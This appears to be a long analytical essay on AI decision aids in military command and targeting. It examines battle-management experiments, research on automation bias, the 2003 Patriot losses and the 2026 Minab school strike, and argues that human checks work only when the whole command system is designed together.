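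Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The company behind the 97% figure put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance before its software used them. The published time of one minute does not appear to include this preparation. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people had to remember it under deliberate time pressure. They also faced problems outside their normal training, including protecting a drifting Navy ship and investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

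The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Henley gives no scores for the other tools and does not say how many plans there were, who judged them or whether the judges knew which plans were machine-generated. Weather was not fully simulated, so organisers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. Ohlund says that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out.

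The result is still impressive as a measure of viability, which War on the Rocks describes as whether a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the make-up of the force. Planning within those limits is mostly a matter of keeping track of them all, so software with the right data should do it well. A viable plan can still fail against an enemy who expects it, and the published percentages do not measure that risk.

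The other sprints support the claim about speed better than the claim about quality. AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* dates the first to April 2025. In Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*, Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, says average decision time fell sevenfold in that sprint. But according to ExecutiveGov, the battle managers worked through one scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them, so practice could account for some of the gain.

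In the second sprint, in July 2025, the software chose weapons for targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software's accuracy was on par with people's and that it generated 30 times more options. One tool's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised that to over 90%. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or over 300 per problem. If 30% of 300 solutions were invalid, there would be 90 invalid ones, and a battle manager who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to look at all 300. The tools ranked their solutions, so in practice the quality of the top few matters most.

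Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team that ran the sprint, described a bad option in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software could choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He also said the software took about eight seconds and people took 16 minutes, a 120-fold difference. But Ohlund told reporters that recommendations came 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). By Claude's count, the software produced ten options and people produced three, which is far less than a 30-fold increase. Claude and Ohlund may have been describing different tools or measures, but the size of the gains is unclear from the published figures.

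In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools from different companies. One identified objects, another matched capabilities to them, and a third produced courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a battle manager whose team could complete five or six tasks in the time one had taken. Ohlund was still analysing the data and gave no viability figure. Such a figure matters more when tools are linked, because mistakes can pass from one to the next. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right only 73% of the time.

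Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which describes a later sprint, gives no viability scores either. In it, Ohlund said future experiments would set ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those would test software on mysteries as well as puzzles, but the organisers will first have to decide what counts as a good plan.

### Anchoring on the first explanation

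Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a battle manager in the third sprint, described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. A starting point saves time, but it can also cause anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see.

Wilcox and Metcalf observed a War College wargame on 18 July 2025 in which the organisers at first discouraged one team from using AI because of problems in earlier games. As soon as the organisers allowed it, the team asked Donovan, then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a solution. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, and the players noticed this only after 30 minutes of play. Even then, one player defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

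The evidence comes from one team and one plan, and Wilcox and Metcalf call it anecdotal. It fits both anchoring and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite better evidence. In their other exercise, by contrast, the students ended with a policy far less aggressive than the machine's first recommendation. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) cites a Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis in which leaders hesitated over AI recommendations and questioned them. People can evidently rely too much or too little on a machine's first answer.

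An experiment could separate anchoring from sensible use of advice. Researchers would randomly give similar teams different first explanations, such as a feint or a hidden battery, and then show all of them the same further evidence. If the teams' final answers still differed according to which explanation they saw first, that explanation would have had a lasting effect. Counting how often people agree with the software would not show this, because agreeing with good advice is reasonable.

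Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem before they give it to the software. In the valley, each analyst could write down two or three explanations before seeing the software's list. This would take a few minutes, which they might not have under attack. It would also show the commander which ideas came from people and which from the software.

### Showing the evidence for several explanations

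Software can set out several explanations, with the evidence for and against each, instead of recommending one answer. Intelligence analysts have long used a paper version called analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer of the CIA developed. Pfaff's staff do something similar when they look for signs of both a feint and a hidden asset.

Suppose the staff begin with the probabilities in the second column below. They then detect a radar signal near the vehicles and see supply trucks arriving every night.

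| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of a radar signal if it is true | Chance of nightly trucks if it is true | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feint | 40% | 30% | 20% | 13% |
| Cover for air defences | 30% | 80% | 60% | 77% |
| Flooded ground | 30% | 10% | 60% | 10% |

The software calculates the last column by multiplying the three percentages in each row and dividing each product by the sum of the products for all rows. This assumes that, for any one explanation, seeing the trucks does not make the signal more or less likely.

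The trucks are as likely to be there if the ground is flooded as if there is an air defence site, so they don't help distinguish between those two explanations. The assessment depends mostly on the radar signal. If the enemy uses decoy transmitters in its feints, a feint might produce a signal 80% of the time instead of 30%. The probability of a feint then rises to 28%, and that of air defences falls to 64%. A system that displayed only "probable air defence site, 77%" would hide how much that figure depends on the assumption about how often feints produce a radar signal.

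Such a table can also mislead. The percentages add up to 100% even if the true explanation is missing, as Taiwan was in the War College exercise. A row for "something else" would at least remind the staff that the list may be incomplete, though nobody can say how likely a radar signal is under an explanation they have not thought of. The staff may also anchor on the machine's list itself, and its probabilities may be guesses that they mistake for measurements.

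Some of the tools in the second sprint gave reasons for their rankings, and DefenseScoop reports that this made battle managers more confident. That is an improvement only if their confidence rises more when the software is right than when it is wrong. Hill and Blair warn that a machine's explanation may sound plausible but have little connection to how it reached its answer. A list of evidence is less prone to this problem, because the staff can check an item on it, such as a radar signal, without knowing how the model works.

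The sprints did not compare this kind of display with a single recommendation. A useful comparison would give each to different staffs, include cases where the software is wrong, and measure how often the staffs are right and how long they take. Time matters because a display that helps analysts who have an hour might be useless to a battle manager who has two minutes.

### When headquarters share a model

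If several headquarters use the same model, they may all accept the same wrong explanation. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this "algorithmic monoculture". They argue that shared AI systems reduce the variety of thinking that commanders need to recognise deception and surprise. Their argument rests on theory, not on an experiment with headquarters.

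Suppose three headquarters each use a model that a certain kind of deception fools 10% of the time. If the models' errors are independent, the deception fools all three only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the headquarters share one model and give it the same data, the deception fools all three 10% of the time, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than one headquarters' answer. Separate models may also share some errors. If 5% of deceptions fool every model and the rest of the errors are independent, the deception fools all three about 5% of the time, and adding a fourth model would barely lower that figure.

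Buying from different companies may therefore give less protection than it appears to. The companies may train their models on much of the same material, and if only one satellite is overhead, a decoy that looks real in its images gives every model the same false input. The article in War on the Rocks notes that an enemy can exploit a staff's trust in this way without touching the software. To measure how much protection a mixture of models gives, testers would have to run them on the same cases and count how often they fail together, because average accuracy does not show how often failures coincide.

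A shared model also has advantages. Developers need to correct an error only once, and headquarters that work from the same explanation can coordinate more easily. A reasonable compromise would be to share the main system but have a small group assess important cases using different sources before seeing the system's answer.

### Following advice that nobody can explain

Hill and Blair argue that commanders will sometimes have to follow machine advice they do not understand. They expect advanced AI to find strategies that people would miss, and they expect the most original ones to be the hardest to explain. Their main example is a move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, but it proved decisive. Commanders who reject every plan they do not understand risk losing to an enemy who accepts such plans.

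Their historical case is General Ulysses S. Grant's campaign against Vicksburg in 1863. Grant left his supply lines and marched between two enemy forces. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman expected disaster but followed orders, and the city fell. Pfaff suggests that Grant's decision may have been a gamble under political pressure. One success also cannot show how often such gambles pay off, since generals who cut themselves off and lost are unlikely to be cited as examples of genius. And Sherman knew and trusted Grant, so he could consider Grant's record as well as the plan.

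Hill and Blair propose giving the same problem to several independently developed AI systems, so that commanders do not have to trust a single machine. If the systems agree, the commander has reason to trust the answer, and if they disagree, people investigate. Hill and Blair base this on artillery practice, where crews fire only when separately calculated solutions match.

This check depends on the systems making different errors, which is less likely if they share a satellite picture or training material. It also works better for artillery than for strategy. A gun aimed at a known point has a narrow range of correct settings, so two matching calculations are good evidence that both are right. A campaign may have many good plans, so two good systems could easily disagree. The plans that pass would tend to be the obvious ones that most systems produce, while a plan as unusual as Grant's would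 probably go to human reviewers, who, by Hill and Blair's own argument, could not understand why it was good.

AlphaGo's case also differs because the rules of Go are fixed and complete, so a program can play an enormous number of games against itself and learn which moves win. Wilcox and Metcalf point out that simulations of war depend on the data that go into them, and a strategy that succeeds in a poor simulation may win only by exploiting its mistakes. They also reject the idea that commanders should carry out strategies they cannot understand, at least while language models fail at basic planning tasks.

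Hill and Blair's argument is strongest for decisions that come up often and are easy to reverse, such as which sensor to move next, because a headquarters can try the advice and record how well it works. A commander can still check much of a campaign plan without knowing why the machine chose it. Sherman could count the army's ammunition without sharing Grant's reasoning. A modern staff can check the fuel, the bridges and the air cover, and work out what happens to the force if the enemy does not react as the plan assumes.

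## Interpretation and decision by people

After checking the fuel and the bridges, a staff knows whether a plan is possible, but it still has to work out what the plan would achieve and whether the result is worth the risk. Pfaff expects people to spend more time on these questions as software takes over the sorting, and he leaves judgment and responsibility with them. This arrangement depends on people noticing when the software's output is misleading, which experiments suggest they often fail to do.

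### Interpretation, decision and approval

Interpretation means working out what a finding implies for the mission. Suppose the staff conclude that the vehicles in the valley are protecting an air defence battery. The battery could wreck the operation if helicopters are due to cross the valley at dawn, but it may hardly matter if they are going elsewhere. The same sensor data can therefore have different implications, depending on the commander's plan.

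When commanders make a decision, they commit the force to an action and accept its risks. In the valley, the commander could strike the battery, delay the helicopters or send them another way. A strike might kill civilians if the staff have misidentified the site, while a longer route uses more fuel and may lose the element of surprise. Software can estimate some of these consequences, but a person has to choose which ones the force will accept.

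Approval means consenting to something that another person or a machine has proposed, and it can also be a decision. A commander who approves a strike in ten seconds may have thought hard about it the day before, when setting limits for the staff who prepared it. Someone who accepts every proposal in a queue can approve many strikes without deciding anything. Both approvals are recorded as a name and a time, so reviewers cannot tell from a log how much judgment went into them. They can learn more by asking what information would have made the approver refuse, and whether that information would have reached them.

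A letter to Congress on the website of ARI, an advocacy group, asks that operators have enough time and information to exercise real judgment rather than rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations. At a hearing in September 2026, witnesses warned legislators that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

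### What a human check needs

To catch a machine's mistakes, a reviewer needs evidence that did not come through the same machine, time to look at it, the skill to recognise a mistake, and the power to stop the action. A reviewer who reopens the image that the software used can see that the software mistook a bus for a missile launcher, but needs a newer image or a report from someone nearby to learn that a launcher drove away after the satellite passed.

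These conditions multiply, so a check can be weak even when each part looks fairly good. Suppose that reviewers have time to examine 80% of a machine's mistakes properly and have separate evidence about half of those. They recognise 80% of the mistakes that this evidence could reveal, and stop the action 90% of the time. They prevent 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 29%, of the mistakes. Perfect recognition would raise this to 36%, and separate evidence for every case would raise it to 58%. With these figures, a second source would help much more than further training, although training could help more in a headquarters with plenty of sources and inexperienced analysts.

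People with the authority to stop an action must also be able to use it in time. An analyst's objection is useless if it arrives after the missile has launched. Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting good recommendations. If they reject one in five correct recommendations because they distrust the software, the headquarters may lose more than it gains from the mistakes they catch.

### Advice about aircraft

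Experiments on automation bias have to separate following bad advice from following advice in general. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports one of the largest such experiments on a military task. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's. Participants practised on five aircraft, with feedback, and then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more, all partly hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied the type of adviser, how thoroughly it had been tested, and whether the recommendation was right.

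In Horowitz and Kahn's model, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. This rose to 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

Changing an answer is often sensible, though. Participants identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, little better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to an adviser. Those who got none right in practice changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. The curve therefore shows how readily people defer to AI, but not how often they were wrong to do so.

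*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets did the same task in May 2025. In the easier rounds, where a careful viewer could work out the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and survey participants did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for survey participants.

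The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. For the public, the two rates were almost equal. The cadets' response is encouraging, since users should place more trust in a system they know to be proven.

It is less clear that military training caused the difference. The cadets scored higher than the public in practice (77% versus 52%) and knew more about AI. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for both, but they could not adjust for everything that distinguishes people who choose a military academy. The two surveys were also three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training probably does not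 represent that of the military as a whole.

### When people reject good advice

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and members of the public did so in 45.1%. On these figures, wrongly rejecting AI advice would be far more common than wrongly following it.

These figures are probably too high. Each of the 236 cadets completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions included AI advice, so about 524 trials would have included it (236 × 5 × 4/9). The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and changed nothing may have been counted as rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish distrust of the machine from ordinary confidence in one's own answer.

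They cite *Vincennes* as a historical example, saying that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification. The official inquiry supports a narrower claim, that Aegis had the aircraft's correct altitude. Sailors identified the aircraft as an F-14, and the captain never saw a correct identification from Aegis that he could have rejected.

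An experiment with a chatbot, described below, provides clearer evidence that people turn down good advice. Participants who had consulted the chatbot failed to adopt its correct answers about 20% of the time with no time limit and about 33% of the time with 30 seconds per question, though some may have run out of time.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people used a chatbot to solve short reasoning puzzles, with participants at the Wharton School's laboratory and online. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and give a confident, intuitive wrong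 answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. With the chatbot, people got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot were also about 12 points more confident on a 100-point scale than people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

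Across all three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, people who consulted the chatbot when it gave a wrong answer followed that answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender".

The 73% covers only the cases in which people chose to ask the chatbot, and they may have asked mainly when they were unsure. The wrong answers were also ones that many people reach without help, so the figure does not show how often the chatbot misled people. In the first experiment, access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, which is a serious effect but much smaller than 73% suggests.

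Time pressure did not clearly make people more likely to follow wrong advice. In the second experiment, they followed it 74.6% of the time without a limit and 72.3% with 30 seconds per puzzle. But under time pressure they were less able to replace a wrong answer with a right one. In the pooled results, hurried participants rejected and corrected 6.2% of wrong answers and rejected another 13.8% without finding the right one. A hurried officer might likewise sense that a recommendation is wrong but have no time to work out a better one.

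Money and feedback helped more. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% for participants without either. They also followed right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Everyone in that group got both money and feedback, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A headquarters could not easily provide such feedback, because it may take days to learn whether the staff identified a target correctly.

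Wrong advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with an AI model that was usually wrong. Participants without AI admitted ignorance 44% of the time and answered 27% correctly. Participants with AI admitted ignorance 3% of the time and answered 9% correctly, and paying them raised these figures only to 8% and 16%. Telling a commander "we don't know" is often the most useful thing an intelligence officer can do, because it gives the commander a reason to send another drone.

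None of these experiments with puzzles or aircraft included a staff. In a staff, an officer can question a colleague, and a lawyer or an artillery officer may look at the same proposal from another angle. But ranks, deadlines and a shared display can also make disagreement harder. The experiments are good evidence of how one person treats a machine's answer, but much weaker evidence of how often a headquarters would act on it.

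### Can a more reliable machine be more dangerous?

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues describe a paradox in which people may watch a machine less carefully as it becomes more reliable, so that its few remaining mistakes do more harm. Whether this added harm outweighs the gain in reliability depends on how much people's attention falls.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Share of those that people catch | Wrong outputs that get through |
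|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 4% |
| 5% | 60% | 2% |
| 5% | 20% | 4% |
| 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 3% | 0% | 3% |

In the first row, the machine is wrong 10% of the time and people catch 60% of its mistakes, so 4% of its outputs are mistakes that get through. If developers halve the error rate but people then catch only 10% of the mistakes, that figure rises to 4.5% and the headquarters is worse off. With the error rate halved, the headquarters is worse off only if the catch rate falls below 20%. A machine that is wrong less than 4% of the time is better than the original with checking, even if nobody checks the new one.

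Experiments support the direction of the effect better than its size. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. That comparison involves consistency as well as accuracy, so it does not show what happens when an already consistent machine becomes more accurate. A reviewer checking for a machine's mistakes is also looking for something rare, but in Wolfe's search experiments the share of targets people found fell by only about a quarter when targets became fifty times rarer. Halving the number of mistakes would have to have a far larger effect than that to reduce the catch rate from 60% to 10%.

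The paradox also requires people to be good checkers to begin with. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected only about 27% of the wrong answers they received, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. If a machine is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 27% of its mistakes, 7.3% of all its answers are mistakes that they miss. Halving the machine's error rate would reduce that to at most 5%, even if reviewers stopped catching any mistakes.

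The share of a machine's mistakes that reviewers catch can fall sharply even if the reviewers stay just as alert. Suppose a machine makes ten mistakes in 100 outputs, six obvious and four subtle, and reviewers catch only the obvious ones. If developers then fix five of the obvious mistakes, reviewers catch one mistake in five instead of six in ten. Four mistakes still get through, so the new machine is no more dangerous than the old one, but the fixes have only reduced the reviewers' work. Developers would do better to concentrate on the mistakes that people miss.

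A more reliable machine may do more harm simply because a headquarters uses it more. If a machine makes 100 proposals a day and 4% are wrong and get through, there are four mistakes a day. If the headquarters trusts a better machine with 1,000 proposals a day and only 2% are wrong and get through, there are 20. Whether that is worse overall depends on what the other 980 proposals achieve and whether people would have attempted them without the machine.

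### Losing the skill to check

People who rely on a machine for long enough may also lose the ability to catch its mistakes. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study, by Budzyń and colleagues, of doctors in Poland who looked for precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced an AI aid and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so the aid may not account for the whole drop.

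If reviewers' ability to catch a machine's mistakes fell in the same proportion, their catch rate would drop from 60% to 47%. With a machine that is wrong 5% of the time, they would then miss errors in 2.6% of cases instead of 2%, which is still better than the 4% with the less reliable machine. Skill loss of that size would therefore not produce the paradox by itself, but it would reduce the gain from the more reliable machine. It would do more harm when the network fails and analysts have to search the images themselves.

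An armed force could measure the loss of skill by testing analysts on images without software before they start using it and again a year later. Some analysts should work without the software during that year, because changes in staff or workload could otherwise look like skill loss. The test would miss recruits who have never searched an image unaided, because they have no skill to lose. They need to be taught what experienced analysts learned on the job.

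### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire at them largely automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the fighter as a ballistic missile.

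The UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry into the Tornado lets readers reconstruct what the people involved could see. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It seemed to be coming straight at them. They queried the target's identification transponder, which friendly aircraft carry, and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

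The Tornado's transponder was not working, and its crew apparently did not know. The Patriot battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had to reach headquarters by radio through another battery. Other units had a fuller picture of the aircraft in the area, and the inquiry thought the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had seen that picture.

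The transponder gave the crew evidence separate from the radar classification, but an unanswered query was ambiguous. If 100 tracks are classified as anti-radiation missiles but 99 are friendly aircraft, and 2% of those aircraft have a faulty transponder, about three tracks will not reply, and only one of them will be a missile. If ten of the 100 are missiles, about 12 will not reply, and ten of them will be missiles. The crew therefore needed to know how often the system mistook aircraft for missiles, but the screen did not show this.

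The Patriot crew could have held fire, but they believed that waiting could kill them. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It also found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and that this crew's training had focused on general threats and included little on recognising false alarms.

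Horowitz and Kahn describe the two losses as combined human and machine failures. In their account, an error in an automated aid started the failures, and an established habit of relying on the automatic settings made them worse. Automation bias in the crews is only part of that explanation. If an army teaches its soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, a soldier who does so is following instructions. Kahn and colleagues make the same point about procedures for AI and attribute such errors to decisions made at higher levels.

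### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), carries Bloomberg's interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. It reports that more than 150 people were killed, at least 123 of them children.

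Some facts do not depend on anonymous officials. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that new walls and entrances had separated it from the base, apparently by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a US Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have. Within a week of the strike, American military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible, according to Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. As of September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

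The account of how it happened comes mainly from anonymous officials, who describe a series of missed opportunities, listed in the table.

| Person or system | Information available | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst, 2019 | Changes to the site | The analyst's remarks went into a system with no link to the main intelligence database |
| Main intelligence database | An old classification of the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Nobody corrected it |
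| Maven | The old classification, along with data on other possible targets | The entry stayed among the proposed targets |
| Some Central Command staff | The information in Maven | They expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence |
| Civilian-harm specialists | Methods for finding out where civilians were | Nobody on the team reviewed the site |

The analyst's remarks from 2019 may never have reached anyone who was choosing targets. Press reports sometimes say that the military ignored warnings, which may be true of some people, but a staff officer cannot ignore a warning in a system they don't see. Training that officer to be more sceptical of AI might not have helped, but a link between that system and the officer's own might have.

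The officials also say that the order for an overwhelming attack left little time to finalise targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Using Maven, staff did in minutes much of the work of preparing target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. If a basic check took ten minutes per target, one person would need about 21 eight-hour days to check 1,000 targets, and ten people would need about two. However, the team was not involved in the planning and civilian-harm reviews were not mandatory, so a larger team might not have seen the site either. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about it.

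This evidence does not establish that AI chose the school. The false classification was years old and already in the database from which the military draws its targets. The site was then among the targets recommended for the first day, but officials have not publicly explained how much of that ranking was done by software and how much by people. According to the Los Angeles Times, Palantir told Bloomberg that there is no evidence its software failed, and that other people are responsible for data quality and for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

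Palantir's statement and the officials' account can both be true if the software did what the contract required but some staff believed it did more. Those staff would have treated the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. Researchers call this an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the automation has not alerted them. The aircraft experiment could not measure such errors, because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice. Low rates of following wrong advice, such as the cadets', are therefore weak evidence of how people behave when a machine gives no warning.

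Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and these have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. The checks should help, but staff will also have more reason to trust a target that the software has not flagged. Staff need to know which databases the checks cover and how old the newest image of each site is.

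A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure went beyond negligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding, though courts might eventually use it as evidence.

In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth once investigators had it, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the work had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had still not released the report. Outsiders therefore do not know what Maven displayed about the site, whether anyone opened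 a recent image, how long each reviewer spent on it, or who gave the final approval. As a result, they cannot tell how much automation bias contributed compared with the bad data and the shortage of time.

In July 2026, three members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, as Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports. The bill would exempt missile defence systems, so it might not cover a case like the Patriot losses. It might not have saved the school either, because the old entry in the intelligence database was a non-AI source, and a commander could have met the requirement by checking the target against that same mistaken entry. A recent satellite image would have been a better check, even if software had helped to find it, because it would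 have shown the walls and the playground.

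## How the design problem changes

A recent satellite image protects a school only if someone has time to open it, the display brings it up before the decision, and a procedure specifies what to do when it contradicts the database. A software supplier usually builds the display, a personnel office decides how many analysts there are, and the headquarters writes the procedure. Each can do its job well and the check of the image against the database can still fail. Designers who take the whole command system as their unit therefore have to optimise how the parts work together, rather than the quality of each part alone.

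### Giving each task to whoever does it better

In the older approach, engineers build the most accurate machine they can, then compare it with a person and give each task to whichever does it better. The second step, which specialists call function allocation, goes back to a 1951 report edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. In 11 statements, the report credited people with noticing faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgment. It credited machines with speed and force, repetitive work, calculation, doing many things at once, and storing information briefly before erasing it.

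Some entries in the Fitts list are out of date, since software now searches images for patterns far faster than analysts can. The list still rules out obviously bad ideas, such as asking an analyst to compare a million image squares a day. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* defends the list on the grounds that it meets six criteria for judging scientific theories, including plausibility and explanatory adequacy.

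A more serious criticism would apply even to an up-to-date list. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that when engineers automate the normal running of an industrial plant, the operators keep whatever could not be automated, including watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail. People are bad at this kind of watching, because nobody can pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Taking over needs more skill than normal running, since something has already gone wrong, but the operators have had less practice. They also need time to work out what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this.

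Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, conclude that assigning each task to whichever does it better, person or machine, cannot solve the problem, because automation changes how people work. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) For example, an analyst who searches images for launchers may also notice a flooded field or a new wall around a school. Nobody assigned the analyst to look for these things, so a list of tasks would not include them, and the headquarters loses this information when software takes over the search.

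Later researchers replaced the either-or choice with a scale of ten levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. Naikar and colleagues (2023) object in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* that the scale still focuses designers on one person, one machine and one task. They cite a study of military transport scheduling in which the machine's options were usually obsolete, partly because the commander's priorities had changed. Planners considered a wider range of solutions than they might have found alone when they could adjust the machine's settings and add their own options, an arrangement that no level on the scale describes well.

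### Choosing the parts together

The difference between the two design problems is easier to see in symbols. Let m be the model, t its alert threshold, d the display, s the staffing and p the procedure. Under the older approach, developers choose m to minimise the machine's own loss, L_AI(m), and other people settle the rest later. In system-level design, the aim is to choose all five together so as to minimise

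E[L(m, t, d, s, p)]

L is the total loss from what happens, including missed targets, mistaken strikes, delays and staffing. E is the average over the situations the headquarters may face, weighted by likelihood, so it has to include bad weather, deception and network failure. The law also restricts the choice, so a designer may not accept unlawful attacks to reduce other parts of L.

Choosing the parts one at a time can leave a headquarters stuck with a poor combination. Suppose these are the expected losses, including the cost of staff, for two thresholds and two sizes of review team:

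| | Small team | Large team |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold, few alerts | 18 | 20 |
| Low threshold, many alerts | 30 | 10 |

A headquarters with a high alert threshold and a small team of reviewers has a loss of 18. If it only hires more reviewers, they have too little to do and the loss rises to 20. If it only lowers the threshold, the team gets more alerts than it can handle and the loss rises to 30. A manager who tested each change separately would reject both, even though making both together would reduce the loss to 10.

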